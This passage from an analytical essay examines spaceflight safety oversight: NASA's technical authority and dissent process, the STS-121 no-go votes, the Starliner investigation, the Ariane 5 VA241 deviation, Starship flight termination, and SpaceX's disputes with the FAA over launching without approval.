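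Board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins". The board wanted NASA to set up an independent Technical Engineering Authority, "responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them", according to the text reprinted by Spaceflight Now. The authority would also verify launch readiness and decide what counted as an anomaly, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own funding and direct authority over shuttle safety.

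The power to classify anomalies matters alongside the power over waivers, because whoever can decide that an event is not an anomaly rarely has to ask for a waiver. Managers needed no one's permission to fly after October 2002 because nothing was officially wrong.

### Technical authority and the dissent path

NASA eventually split the board's proposed powers among three groups of officials instead of giving them to one new body. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) lists the groups as engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical. *Technical Authority FAQs* places all three on the institutional side of the agency, separate from the programmes, so a chief engineer assigned to a project reports up a different line from the project's manager.

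The two lines matter most when people disagree. If a technical authority and a programme manager cannot settle a dispute, it goes up one level in each line, to more senior officials who are still separate from each other. It keeps rising until the officials agree or it reaches the NASA Administrator, who heads both lines and decides.

Individual engineers have a similar route, which NASA called "Dissenting Opinion" until 2020 and now calls "Formal Dissent". An engineer first takes the concern and the reasons for it to a team leader, a supervisor or the chair of the board making the decision. If that doesn't resolve it, the engineer can put the dissent in a memorandum or present it in person. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* says that management must document its decision, give it to the dissenter and keep it in the project's record. A dissenter who is still unsatisfied may appeal level by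 level, up to the Administrator. Technical authorities are responsible for guiding the dissent through these steps.

According to the National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018), the dissenter must believe that a decision needs to change "for the good of NASA", which can mean safety or the success of a mission or project.

NASA counts a disagreement as a formal dissent only if the dissenter has a sound rationale, thinks the matter is important enough for higher management to decide, and asks for the process. NASA's training slides, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, list "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" among the views that don't qualify. These requirements keep senior officials from having to settle every difference of taste, but they also leave out people who have serious doubts and are prepared to go along.

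These rules fix part of what went wrong before Challenger. Under them, Boisjoly's objection would not have depended on Reinartz passing it up, at least if Boisjoly had worked for NASA. But they are still only rights to escalate, and even the technical authorities ultimately answer to the Administrator, who is also responsible for budgets, launch dates and relations with Congress. The board had asked for an authority with no connection to schedule or cost. NASA could keep those concerns away from a chief engineer, but not from the Administrator, who settles the chief engineer's disputes. Range safety officers don't answer to the Administrator because they work for the military.

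### STS-121: two votes of "no-go"

When the shuttle returned to flight in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off the tank again, though it missed the orbiter. NASA removed the foam ramp that had shed it, but 34 smaller ones, called ice/frost ramps, remained over brackets on the outside of the tank. The shuttle Discovery was due to launch on the next flight, STS-121, on 1 July 2006.

Engineers disagreed about how dangerous the remaining ramps were. According to *Debate still rages about shuttle fuel tank foam risks* (Harwood, 2006), the engineering community wanted to classify the risk as "probable/catastrophic", meaning that foam from a ramp would probably destroy an orbiter at some point in the shuttle's last 17 flights. Other engineers thought that overstated the likelihood.

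The disagreement was partly about what the flight record could prove. Spaceflight Now reported that engineers believed no piece larger than 0.2 pounds would come off a ramp, but they could not rule it out. Something seemed to be limiting the size of the pieces, but they did not know what. This resembles the reasoning about O-ring erosion before Challenger, but in 2006 NASA's two most senior technical officials rejected it.

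Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, had already opposed sending the tank to Florida with the old ramps. At the flight readiness review at Kennedy Space Center on 16 and 17 June, they voted "no-go", wanting NASA to redesign the ramps first. Michael Griffin, the Administrator, heard the arguments and decided to launch.

*Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision* (Harwood, 2006) reported that Griffin did not accept that the ramps were a "probable/catastrophic" threat. NASA also had no better ramp to install. It had begun a redesign, but a large chunk of the new ramp blew off in a wind tunnel, while the old one lost only a little foam in similar conditions. According to *NASA Clears Foam Debris Issue for Next Shuttle Flight*, Wayne Hale, who ran the shuttle programme, wanted to check in flight that removing the larger ramp had worked before making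 another structural change, because the removal was the biggest such change to the shuttle launch system since its first flight. Changing one thing at a time is good engineering practice, but it is a less persuasive reason to fly if the part left alone might destroy the vehicle.

Griffin openly considered the schedule. NASA planned to retire the shuttle in 2010 and needed it to finish the space station. He argued that a delay would squeeze the remaining flights into less time and create worse pressure later. He may well have been right, but a manager can make the same argument about almost any delay, and it gets stronger as a deadline approaches.

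O'Connor and Scolese wrote their objections by hand on the Certificate of Flight Readiness, but it took effect without their agreement. Harwood (2006) reported in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* that Discovery would be the first shuttle to fly with a system formally classed as an "unacceptable risk".

### Why they did not appeal

The dissenters could not appeal further inside NASA because the Administrator, Griffin, had made the decision himself. They could have resigned or gone to Congress. Instead, they wrote on the certificate that they did not oppose his decision, according to *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006).

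O'Connor and Scolese thought the foam endangered the shuttle but not the astronauts. If it damaged the heat shield, the crew could shelter on the space station and wait for a rescue flight. Two days after the review, they wrote in a joint statement that "our crew can safely return from this mission" (O'Connor and Scolese, 2006, *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery*). They still believed NASA should redesign the ramps before flying.

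NASA published the statement after Griffin had decided, and both men worked for him, so their public confidence is somewhat weaker evidence of what they thought. But the notes on the certificate had already distinguished risk to the crew from risk to the vehicle. Scolese repeated that distinction to reporters, calling a stay on the station undesirable but viable, according to *STS-121 Launch Dissent Stemmed From Risk to Shuttle, Not Astronauts*. Both men could live with the decision, which is the test in NASA's training slides, so their disagreement might not have qualified as a formal dissent.

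The refuge plan lowered the risk to Discovery's astronauts, but it would have transferred some of that risk to their rescuers. The rescue shuttle would presumably have needed a fuel tank with the same kind of ramps, since NASA had no better design ready. If foam had crippled Discovery, NASA would have had to expose a second crew to the same hazard just after learning that it was real.

NASA's reforms got O'Connor and Scolese's objection to Griffin in 2006, but their vote was advisory and could not stop the launch. Griffin, who had the final say, heard both cases in full before he decided. Their dissent was recorded, and within days the public knew who had disagreed and why. This was still much better than January 1986, when the people who launched Challenger did not know that anyone had objected.

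### What one safe flight could show

Discovery launched on 4 July 2006, after two weather delays, and landed safely on the 17th. Cameras recorded some foam coming off the tank, but none of it did serious damage.

The flight was a good test of Hale's concern, because a fault in the tank's new shape would probably have shown up in the pictures, but it was weak evidence about who had been right about the ice/frost ramps. If "probable" meant an even chance of losing an orbiter over 17 flights, the risk on each flight would be about 4 percent (0.96^17 ≈ 0.5). Even if O'Connor and Scolese were right, Discovery would then have had about a 96 percent chance of returning safely.

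If the true risk was only 0.5 percent per flight, which would fit Griffin's view, Discovery would return 99.5 times in 100. The landing was almost no evidence for either estimate, because someone who thought the two equally likely before the launch should have lowered the probability of the higher one only from 50 percent to about 49 percent.

The shuttle's later record does not settle the matter either. Including STS-121, it flew 21 more times without losing an orbiter. At a 4 percent risk per flight, a run of 21 flights without a loss would happen about 42 percent of the time, and NASA changed the ramps in the meantime. Griffin may have been right, but the safe landing of STS-121 should not have counted for much when managers next weighed a chief engineer's "no-go."

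### Launching Starliner with a leak

The 2024 dispute centred on Starliner, a capsule built by Boeing. In 2014 NASA awarded fixed-price contracts to Boeing ($4.2 billion) and SpaceX ($2.6 billion) to carry astronauts to the space station. It wanted two different vehicles so that it could still reach the station if one was grounded. SpaceX's Crew Dragon has carried astronauts since 2020. Starliner had problems on uncrewed test flights in 2019 and 2022, and its first crewed flight was repeatedly delayed.

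In May 2024, a faulty valve on the rocket ended a countdown with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard Boeing's Starliner capsule. Engineers then found that Starliner had a small leak of helium, which pushes propellant to the thrusters. Replacing the seal would have meant taking the capsule off the rocket, and NASA and Boeing decided to fly with the leak. Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew programme, told reporters that Starliner could handle the leak even if it grew a hundredfold.

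While studying the leak, engineers found a separate design flaw. NASA required the propulsion system to be able to bring the capsule out of orbit after any two failures, and in some circumstances it could not. The flaw dated from early in Starliner's development, but nobody identified it until the weeks before launch, according to the investigators' findings reprinted by SpaceQ (2026). NASA and Boeing worked out a backup way to leave orbit and launched on 5 June.

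The estimate of how far one leak could grow did not cover the others, and seven of the eight helium manifolds in the service module leaked during the mission. Investigators thought the oxidizer, one of the two propellants, had most likely caused the leaks by degrading the seals. Thruster failures, not the leaks, caused the emergency. Five thrusters failed as Starliner approached the station, and the capsule briefly lost full control of its movement. It could not move forward to dock until the crew and controllers had recovered four of the thrusters.

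NASA had accepted that danger too. Thrusters had failed on both uncrewed flights, and tests before the 2019 flight had indicated that heat might push them past their qualified limits. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes the investigators' conclusion that NASA accepted the risk "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's Administrator in December 2025, said that earlier inquiries had often stopped before finding the direct cause or accepted a failure as unexplained. As with the foam and the O-rings, each flight Starliner survived made the next one easier to approve.

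The published accounts of the investigation mention no technical authority who voted against the launch. Pressure to launch had built up for years. In the five years before the flight, Starliner was within six months of a planned launch date for 41 months, about two-thirds of the time, which left the team little quiet time to reopen old decisions. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Isaacman blamed more than 30 launch attempts for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". He must have been counting planned dates, since Starliner had been through only a handful of countdowns.

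### Two months of argument over the way home

The astronauts had expected to stay on the station for about a week, but NASA kept them there while it and Boeing investigated why the thrusters had failed. In late June, NASA and Boeing announced plans to repeat the in-flight firings with a thruster on the ground at White Sands, New Mexico, according to The Space Review (2024). Boeing was confident that Starliner could bring its crew home, but many of NASA's engineers were not, because nobody could reliably predict how the thrusters would behave on the way down.

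The commercial crew programme and Boeing came out early in favour of undocking. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes the investigators' account of how leaders in both organisations kept signalling that they were ready. The technical authorities, the space station programme and the flight operations staff felt that these leaders undervalued or ignored them. Some people stopped trying, and one interviewee recalled colleagues asking "Why bother?" because the man in charge had already chosen a direction.

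Some of those leaders had worked on the shuttle, and interviewees suspected that this had shaped their thinking. The crew of a damaged shuttle usually had nowhere to shelter and no other way home, so managers learned to accept some risk in flying it back. In 2024 the astronauts were already on the station and a Crew Dragon could fetch them, so managers didn't have to accept the risk, but the old habit may have made them think they did.

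Objectors also felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. The burden of proof had also been reversed before Challenger and during Columbia's last flight, when engineers had to justify asking for photographs.

NASA's dissent path did not help much at this stage. NASA defines a formal dissent as a disagreement with a decision or action. About ten days before the final decision, according to The Space Review, officials answered rumours of formal dissents by saying there was nothing to dissent from yet, because they had not reached a consensus. The programme's leaders had made their preference clear but had not decided, so engineers could feel the pressure of a decision for weeks before there was one to appeal. Russ DeLoach, NASA's chief of safety, presented the slow pace as a deliberate effort to bring out every concern. He was probably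 right that a quicker decision would have been worse.

The discussions went badly. Interviewees described yelling in meetings, and one called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". Roulette reported for Reuters that another told the investigators there was no clear path for resolving conflicts between the teams, even though NASA had had a formal one for well over a decade. The mission managers published no agenda, so engineers attended every meeting in case the crew's return was decided there. According to Compliance Podcast Network's *The Starliner, Culture and Compliance*, people also reported that colleagues had dismissed questions as "too detailed" or "out of scope". The commercial crew programme complained in turn that outsiders were swamping it with input.

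### Why Starliner came home empty

Senior officials outside the programme eventually had to step in to ensure that engineers analysed more data before anyone decided. The investigators call this a "governance intervention". They also say that changes in key Boeing personnel made later discussions more productive. On 24 August 2024 the Administrator, Bill Nelson, announced that Starliner would return without a crew.

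The objectors in 2024 got the result they wanted, but their objections were advisory, as O'Connor's and Scolese's had been in 2006, and no rule obliged Nelson to agree. The intervention came closest to a binding refusal because it kept the programme from settling the question on its own. Escalation therefore worked, though late and after considerable damage to working relationships.

Having an alternative probably mattered more than the procedure. NASA could refuse to bring two astronauts home on Starliner without stranding them, though the refusal embarrassed Boeing and kept them in space until March 2025. In 2006 the station made it easier to go ahead, because the dissenters could tolerate a launch they thought unwise if the crew would have somewhere to go. An escape route can make it easier to say no or to say yes, depending on which choice's consequences it makes less serious.

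Starliner landed safely in New Mexico without a crew in September 2024, but another thruster failed during the descent, this time in the crew module. That left the capsule with a single thruster for one direction of control, and investigators found that losing it "would have resulted in a loss of crew". As with Discovery, the safe landing could not show that the risk had been acceptable. The thruster failure was better evidence, and it supported the people who had wanted Starliner to return without a crew.

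### The investigation and what followed

In February 2025 NASA appointed an independent team to investigate the flight. The team interviewed 66 people about the organisational side and finished in November, but Isaacman did not release its report until 19 February 2026. The interviews took place after NASA had decided not to bring the crew home on Starliner, which probably made it easier to criticise the programme's leaders. But the accounts agree closely, and several people raised the conduct of the meetings unprompted.

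Isaacman called the failures of leadership more troubling than the hardware problems. He had political reasons to be hard on an earlier administration's project, and he had flown twice on the rival Crew Dragon. But the investigators finished before he took office, and the root causes they identified included NASA's own conduct. NASA was so hands-off with Boeing that it learned too little about the capsule. Boeing did too little engineering work to ensure that the parts suited the conditions they would face. The commercial crew programme wanted two successful providers so much that it accepted more risk.

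In NASA's press release, Isaacman admitted that the goal of having two providers had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the flight. The goal is also a safety measure, since a second vehicle protects the station against the loss of the first. This makes the goal harder to resist than a plain commercial motive, because a manager can favour a risky flight and sincerely believe it serves safety. Isaacman still wants more than one way to carry crews. He promised "leadership accountability" but gave few details.

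The investigators recommended classing the flight as a "Type A mishap", NASA's most serious category, and Isaacman agreed. The category covers the loss of a crewed spacecraft, damage of $2 million or more, and an unexpected departure from controlled flight. Isaacman put the cost at about 100 times the threshold. Members of NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside group that reviews the agency's safety, thought NASA should have made a declaration soon after the docking. That would have given NASA's safety office more responsibility for the investigation, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. Without it, panel member Charlie Precourt said, nobody was clear for an excessively long period about who owned the risk or had the authority to decide.

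Before Starliner launched, the panel's members had asked NASA who would manage the risks, and NASA had assured them that everyone understood their responsibilities, The Spokesman-Review reported. The panel later warned that unclear roles could leave decisions about risk to contractors, whose interests might differ from NASA's.

In 2024 a crewed capsule lost control near the space station, and NASA did not formally classify the event for months. Technical authorities could object to the programme's proposals for the thrusters, but the programme still largely ran the discussion. The Columbia board had identified a similar problem in 2003, when it wanted an independent authority to decide what counted as an anomaly. Foam had hit a booster in 2002, and managers had classified the strike as something less serious than an anomaly.

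NASA took 21 months to classify Boeing's 2024 flight as a serious mishap, partly because its rules on reporting mishaps were ambiguous, according to *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a report published on 30 June 2026 by NASA's inspector general, the agency's internal auditor. The report also found that NASA had trusted Boeing too much because of the company's long experience, and had accepted unrealistic schedules for its test flights. One of the report's six recommendations concerned classifying such events in time.

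*NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (2026) reports the auditors' finding that the helium leaks and propulsion failures were still unresolved in March 2026. Starliner's next flight will carry cargo, and NASA does not expect to certify the capsule for astronauts before 2027.

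## Ariane 5 in 2018 and Starship in 2023: when the power to destroy was not used or worked late

On 25 January 2018 an Ariane 5 rocket left Kourou, the European launch site in French Guiana, and flew 20 degrees south of its planned course. Safety officers could have destroyed it, but they let it fly on past the town of Kourou, and it reached orbit. On 20 April 2023 the onboard computer of SpaceX's first full Starship sent the command to destroy the rocket. Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder, estimated that the rocket kept tumbling for about 40 seconds after that. Neither flight hurt anyone.

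### The usual value on an unusual mission

Flight VA241 carried two communications satellites, SES-14 and Al Yah 3, and was supposed to head almost due east over the Atlantic. Engineers give a rocket's heading as an azimuth, an angle measured clockwise from north, so due east is 90 degrees.

Ariane 5 steered by two inertial units, which track a rocket's movements from a reference direction set before launch. That reference was usually 90 degrees. On this mission, Al Yah 3 had to leave the rocket at a right angle to the direction of travel, which would have pushed one of the gyroscopes out of its proper range, according to Seradata's *Arianespace knows cause of Ariane 5 flight deviation* (2018). Engineers therefore planned to align the units at 70 degrees, but the specification still gave 90, so the rocket flew its planned trajectory rotated 20 degrees to the south.

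An independent inquiry led by the European Space Agency's inspector general found that the standard quality checks had missed the wrong value, according to Arianespace, the company that sold the launch. Seradata attributes this to how rarely anyone changed the setting. Since 90 was correct for most launches, a checker who compared it with earlier flights would probably have seen nothing odd.

The French space agency, CNES, is responsible for flight safety at Kourou. Its staff check the trajectory that a launch company submits, according to *Space Launch and Reentry Activities from Europe's Spaceport (CSG) in French Guiana* (Buchaillot, 2024), a presentation by one of its engineers. That check probably could not have caught the mistake, because the planned trajectory was correct. The warnings issued to ships before the launch matched a heading of roughly 90 to 92 degrees. Everyone could honestly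 have said "go", as with Atlas-Centaur 67.

Spaceflight101's *Figuring out the Ariane 5 VA241 Anomaly* describes French newspaper reports that ArianeGroup, the rocket's manufacturer, had also dropped a second check of the flight program to save money. ArianeGroup and Arianespace denied changing their procedures. Lachaud (2018), in *Fiabilité du lanceur Ariane*, an exchange in the French parliament, repeated the claim, and the research minister, Frédérique Vidal, replied that the procedures were identical to those for earlier launches. If she was right, the same checks could have missed the same mistake on any earlier flight that needed an unusual value.

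### Forty seconds to decide

In an analysis it calls "non-authoritative", Spaceflight101 reconstructed the flight from videos, photographs of the rocket passing the Moon, and a 2017 paper on safety procedures at Kourou. It estimates that the rocket's actual heading was about 112 degrees and that its ground track came no closer than 1.1 kilometres to the town.

Four safety officers were on duty in a room separate from the main control centre. One monitored the rocket's telemetry, another monitored its path, and a third was on standby. Only the chief safety officer could order the rocket destroyed. Their displays showed data from three radars and onboard sensors that were independent of the rocket's guidance system.

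Spaceflight101 estimates that the deviation would have been evident on those displays within 15 seconds of liftoff, and that the officers would have known about it within half a minute. They could safely destroy a rocket launched from that pad only in the first 40 seconds, which left them between 10 and 25 seconds to work out what was happening and act.

According to Buchaillot's presentation, the flight safety team sends the destruct command if a rocket crosses the limit of its safety corridor. VA241 almost certainly crossed that limit. The northern and southern limits quoted for launches from Kourou are headings of −10.5 and 93.5 degrees, though some sources give them only for Soyuz rockets.

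Officials and outside analysts have offered several reasons why the officers did nothing:

- Spaceflight101 infers that a second boundary protected the town itself, and that a rocket heading less than about 113 degrees would stay outside it. Its estimate for VA241 is 112.4 degrees, give or take 0.6, so the rocket may have missed the boundary by very little.
- Industry officials said that the rocket was performing well apart from its direction, and that debris from destroying it would have endangered local people more than letting it continue.
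- Vidal told parliament that the rocket came closer to Kourou than on earlier launches but did not fly over it. She added that it worked perfectly and so was never dangerous.

Vidal's argument depends on hindsight. The officers saw a rocket going the wrong way while its telemetry looked normal, and they could not have found the cause in a few seconds. For all they knew, the fault could turn the rocket further towards the town.

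The industry officials' argument is better. Suppose a healthy Ariane 5 had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing while it passed the town. Even if the unexplained deviation made failure 100 times as likely, the chance would have been 1 in 10, whereas destroying the rocket there would have made falling wreckage certain.

But that argument only covers the time after the rocket came close to the town, not the first 40 seconds, when destroying it was supposed to be safe. The officers may have decided that the rocket would stay clear of the town, or they may have run out of time before they could decide. The second possibility is more worrying, because it would mean the rule required people to act faster than they could.

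It is also unclear how safe those 40 seconds were on the wrong course. CNES allows a launch only if the wind would not carry toxic substances or large debris to residential areas after a destruct command. Its staff presumably checked this for the planned corridor, and the result may have been different for a rocket flying towards the town.

Letting the rocket continue also created a risk at sea. Its two boosters were supposed to fall about 545 kilometres from the pad, in an area authorities had warned ships to avoid. A 20-degree error would have moved them about 190 kilometres from the middle of that area, where ships had received no warning.

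### What the managers' screens showed

The managers and guests in the main control room learned of the problem much later than the safety officers would have. The range operations manager kept announcing a normal flight because the engines and the rocket's speed and altitude were normal. Contact ended 9 minutes 26 seconds after liftoff, when the rocket left the view of a ground station that was following the planned path. SpaceNews reports that the loss of contact caused alarm. Even then, the webcast commentator went on describing the planned events as fact until 33 minutes into the flight, and announced that SES-14 had separated successfully.

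One map showed the deviation, but the webcast displayed it only intermittently, once for eight seconds and once for three. About eight minutes into the flight, the rocket's marker on that map jumped back to the planned path. According to Spaceflight101, the display had probably switched from radar data to the rocket's own navigation data. Those data could not reveal the error because the rocket calculated its position from the wrong reference direction.

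Whoever holds the power to stop a rocket needs a way to see that it has gone off course that doesn't depend on the system they are checking. The safety officers had radar. If the managers in the main control room had held the destruct authority instead, they would not have noticed the error until after the range's control of the rocket had ended, at about eight minutes.

The officers at Kourou still have this job. Euronews' *Neutralisation protocol* (2026) describes how CNES staff track Ariane 6, the successor to Ariane 5, in real time and can destroy it. But CNES (2026) has announced a programme to develop an autonomous safety system for rockets launched from Kourou. The French company Safran Space is to build the unit that makes the decision and demonstrate it in flight.

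An onboard system could respond faster than the officers did in 2018, but it could also repeat the rocket's error. If it took its alignment from the same specification, it would not have detected VA241's deviation. To avoid this, it would need an independent source of position, such as satellite navigation. Its designers will also have to decide in advance what it should do when a healthy rocket leaves its corridor near a town, which gives them longer than 25 seconds to consider the question.

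### Starship's late break-up

When Starship lifted off on its first full flight, the foundation of the launch pad at Boca Chica, Texas, failed and threw debris and sand into the air. SpaceX later said that leaking propellant had caused fires at the bottom of the booster, the rocket's lower stage. The fires cut the connection to the main flight computer, and SpaceX lost control of most of the engines and then of the whole vehicle.

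According to the FAA's letter to SpaceX closing the investigation (FAA, 2023), the rocket left its expected trajectory, its autonomous flight safety system issued a destruct command, and the rocket broke up "after an unexpected delay". It had climbed about 25 miles, according to Insurance Journal's *SpaceX's Starship Probe Ends With 63 Regulatory Fixes* (2023). SpaceX timed the break-up at 237 seconds after ignition. If the delay was 40 seconds, as Musk estimated, the system issued the command a little over three minutes into the flight.

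The computer detected the problem and applied its rules, and SpaceX said that every detonator fired. But the explosives did not break up the rocket, which tumbled in one piece. The air at that altitude is very thin and may not have exerted enough force to tear the damaged rocket apart until it fell lower.

A delay of 40 seconds could be disastrous on another flight. At the 5 kilometres a second used in the earlier destruct-line example, an impact point would travel 200 kilometres in that time. Starship was tumbling over the Gulf of Mexico and had stopped accelerating, so its impact point probably moved far less. Even so, a rocket that stays whole can carry its propellant to the surface.

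The FAA's 0.999 reliability standard would not necessarily have exposed the weakness, because engineers meet it largely through design rules and component tests. Every battery and detonator could pass its tests while the charges were still too weak to break open this particular rocket quickly. A stop mechanism has to work in the conditions where it will be needed. For Starship, these included tumbling in thin air, and nobody had tried to destroy such a large vehicle in those conditions before April 2023.

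### What the FAA required before the next flight

The FAA had SpaceX investigate its own accident under FAA oversight, with NASA and the US National Transportation Safety Board as observers. SpaceX's report, dated 21 August, listed 63 corrective actions, including redesigning hardware to prevent leaks and fires, strengthening the pad, and doing more analysis and testing of the autonomous flight safety system.

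The FAA accepted the report on 7 September, but SpaceX still could not fly. The licence covered only one launch, so SpaceX had to apply for a change to it and provide evidence that it had carried out the corrective actions, though only those directly tied to public safety. Musk had already said the next rocket was ready and "awaiting FAA license approval", according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA concludes Starship mishap investigation, 63 corrective actions needed before second flight* (2023).

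This arrangement put the burden of proof on SpaceX. The FAA did not have to show that the destruct system would fail again, and if officials did nothing, Starship stayed on the ground. The weakness was that the FAA depended on SpaceX's account of what had gone wrong. The report also remained secret because it contained proprietary information, so outsiders could not check whether the new tests resembled the conditions of the flight.

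SpaceX said it had improved the safety system and requalified it. On the second flight, in November 2023, the upper stage's six engines shut down and the system ended the flight about eight minutes after liftoff, as the flight safety rules required.

### Debris over the Caribbean

Starship's upper stage failed during the climb again on its seventh flight, on 16 January 2025. SpaceX lost contact with it about eight and a half minutes after liftoff. The company's later analysis found that the safety system then triggered automatically, and that the stage broke up about three minutes after contact ended. The launch team no longer had any data from the vehicle, which shows why a rocket should be able to destroy itself without a command from the ground.

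The debris still fell over the Turks and Caicos Islands. Air traffic controllers held or diverted aircraft, and the FAA confirmed one report of minor damage to a car on the islands, but no injuries. On the next flight, on 6 March, the upper stage lost several engines, tumbled and broke up. People in Florida and the Bahamas saw the debris, and the FAA briefly stopped departures to several Florida airports.

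Once a rocket is flying fast at high altitude, its wreckage can spread over hundreds of kilometres, and the rocket may already have passed the safest place to break it up.

By March 2025, Starship had failed during the climb on four of its eight flights. If the rocket in the earlier worked example failed that often, instead of 2% of the time, and had no termination system, it would cause 25 expected casualties per 10,000 launches, 25 times the FAA's limit. A termination system that works 999 times in 1,000 would cut that to 2.5 per million launches, well within the limit, but only if it keeps all the wreckage away from people whenever it works, which Starship's system did not do in January 2025.

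Before Starship's ninth flight, in May 2025, the FAA extended the area closed to aircraft from about 885 nautical miles to about 1,600, covering the airspace from Texas past the Turks and Caicos. It also required SpaceX to launch outside the busiest hours for air traffic. Those measures reduced the danger to aircraft but not to people on the islands beneath the flight path. The upper stage got past the Caribbean before it lost control, and it broke up over the Indian Ocean.

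## SpaceX and the FAA, 2020 to 2024: launching without the required approval

SpaceX needs an FAA licence to launch, so the FAA could require Starship's ninth flight to avoid the busiest hours for air traffic. But the FAA cannot physically stop a launch, as a Space Force range can. A company that runs its own countdown can launch despite the FAA's refusal and face the consequences later, as SpaceX did in December 2020. In June 2023, SpaceX launched using new procedures that the FAA had warned it would not approve in time.

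### The blast limit at Boca Chica

SN8 was a prototype of Starship's upper stage, built to climb several miles above SpaceX's private site at Boca Chica, Texas, and land again. The FAA was worried about the shock wave if SN8 exploded. In some weather, a shock wave travels well beyond the area it would normally affect. It may not hurt someone standing in the open, but it can damage buildings and injure the people inside, as Eleazer explains in *Putting the SpaceX-FAA dispute in context*. When a ship full of fertiliser blew up at Texas City in 1947, some places suffered more damage than others closer to the ship. Because the effect depends on the weather, someone has to recalculate the risk on launch day.

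On government ranges, safety staff from outside the launch company calculate the risk to the public. Boca Chica had no such staff, so SpaceX did the calculations itself, subject to the FAA's limits on public risk. SpaceX later admitted that the site "was not mature enough" to function as a range.

According to documents obtained for The Verge's *SpaceX ignored last-minute warnings from the FAA before December Starship launch* (2021), SpaceX tried to launch on 8 December 2020 with the FAA's approval but scrubbed because of an engine problem. By the next day the weather had changed, and the FAA's models showed that an explosion could endanger nearby homes. At 1:42 p.m. SpaceX asked the FAA to waive the limit. The FAA refused about an hour later, and SpaceX stopped the countdown.

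SpaceX's director of launch operations soon restarted the countdown, under "the impression that" the company's data were good enough. Fifteen minutes before liftoff, FAA officials told SpaceX staff that the data were not sufficient. The staff left the meeting for the control room. Minutes before liftoff, an FAA inspector on an open phone line warned the control room that a launch would violate the licence. Staff there ignored the warning because they "assumed that the inspector did not have the latest information". SN8 flew and exploded on landing, injuring no one.

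This account comes largely from SpaceX's own report, and the company had good reason to present the launch as a misunderstanding. Even so, it reflects badly on SpaceX. SN8 launched on an automatic timer, so after the countdown began nobody had to give a final "go", and anyone in doubt had to act to stop the launch. Wayne Monteith, who headed the FAA's space division, complained that SpaceX had relied on "impressions" and "assumptions" instead of "procedural checks and positive affirmations".

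SpaceX argued that the FAA's blast software was sometimes inaccurate or too conservative, and that users could manipulate it to get different results for the same scenario. SpaceX may have been right about the software, but it had asked for permission to exceed the maximum public risk, according to SpaceNews (2021), so it knew that it did not meet the limit as the FAA calculated it. Monteith thought SpaceX's own methods "appeared to be hastily developed to meet a launch window".

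The lack of injuries doesn't settle the argument, just as Discovery's safe landing didn't in 2006. If SN8's risk was ten times the FAA's limit, and any accident that hurt people would have hurt only one person, the flight still had a 999 in 1,000 chance of hurting nobody.

### Why SpaceX paid no fine for SN8

The FAA required SpaceX to investigate the launch, including the company's safety culture, and suspended any testing at Boca Chica that could affect the public until it had approved SpaceX's corrective actions. The next prototype, SN9, was due to fly on 28 January 2021. Eleazer writes that about five hours before the planned launch, the FAA told SpaceX it had not approved it. The FAA gave approval late on 1 February, and SN9 flew the next day. The FAA then said it expected to take no further enforcement action over SN8.

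People involved in the investigation gave The Verge two reasons. Investigators could not determine whether SpaceX had broken its licence deliberately, and FAA officials thought that grounding Starship for two months would hurt SpaceX, which was in a hurry, more than "relatively trivial fines".

The reasoning about the fines was sound, but the grounding was probably a much milder penalty than its two-month length suggests. SpaceX had hoped to launch SN9 on 28 January and launched it five days later, on 2 February. Unless the suspension had already slowed the work on SN9, launching without permission delayed SpaceX by less than a week.

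Jared Zambrano-Stout, a former official in the FAA's launch licensing office, warned that failing to enforce licences would damage the FAA's credibility with Congress. A House committee opened an inquiry into the launch and into whether the FAA had come under pressure. According to Silicon Republic's *SpaceX faces scrutiny over launch safety requirements* (2021), the FAA found that SpaceX had launched "without demonstrating" that the blast risk was within the limit, which means the burden of proof was on SpaceX.

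SpaceX agreed to more than a dozen corrective measures. It proposed to stop the countdown whenever an FAA inspector reported a violation, and it required a human operator to give a final "go" in later Starship launches. Monteith also required an inspector to be in Texas for every prototype launch.

The inspector's presence made a refusal harder to ignore, but it also made one official easy to blame. In March 2021 an inspector who had waited all week for SN11 to launch went home for the weekend. SpaceX emailed on Sunday to ask for a Monday launch, and the inspector missed the message at first. Musk tweeted that the inspector had been "unable to reach Starbase in time", and SN11 flew on Tuesday.

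### The poll two hours before launch

The 2023 dispute was over a Falcon 9 launch from Cape Canaveral, where the Space Force range was still overseeing public safety. SpaceX's launch licence included a communications plan that placed the control room in a building at NASA's Kennedy Space Center and required an initial readiness poll of the launch team two hours before liftoff.

On 2 May SpaceX asked the FAA to approve a revised plan that added a new control room, in a building called Hangar X, and removed that poll. On 15 June the FAA replied that it would not approve the plan before the launch scheduled for 18 June, and on 16 June it said it would not modify the licence by then either. SpaceX launched PSN Satria, an Indonesian communications satellite, on 18 June from the new control room and without the poll, according to the FAA's *Notice of Proposed Civil Penalty* (2024).

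The FAA accused SpaceX of breaking two rules that require a company to follow its own launch plans and to launch in accordance with its application. The poll two hours before launch was binding because SpaceX had written it into its plan, which the FAA had made part of the licence. SpaceX argued that no regulation requires a poll at that time, and that it polls the team later, before loading propellant. This is probably true but does not address the accusation.

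SpaceX also said that moving the control room needed no approval. This claim is hard to reconcile with its request of 2 May, or with a second request three days before the launch that covered only the control room.

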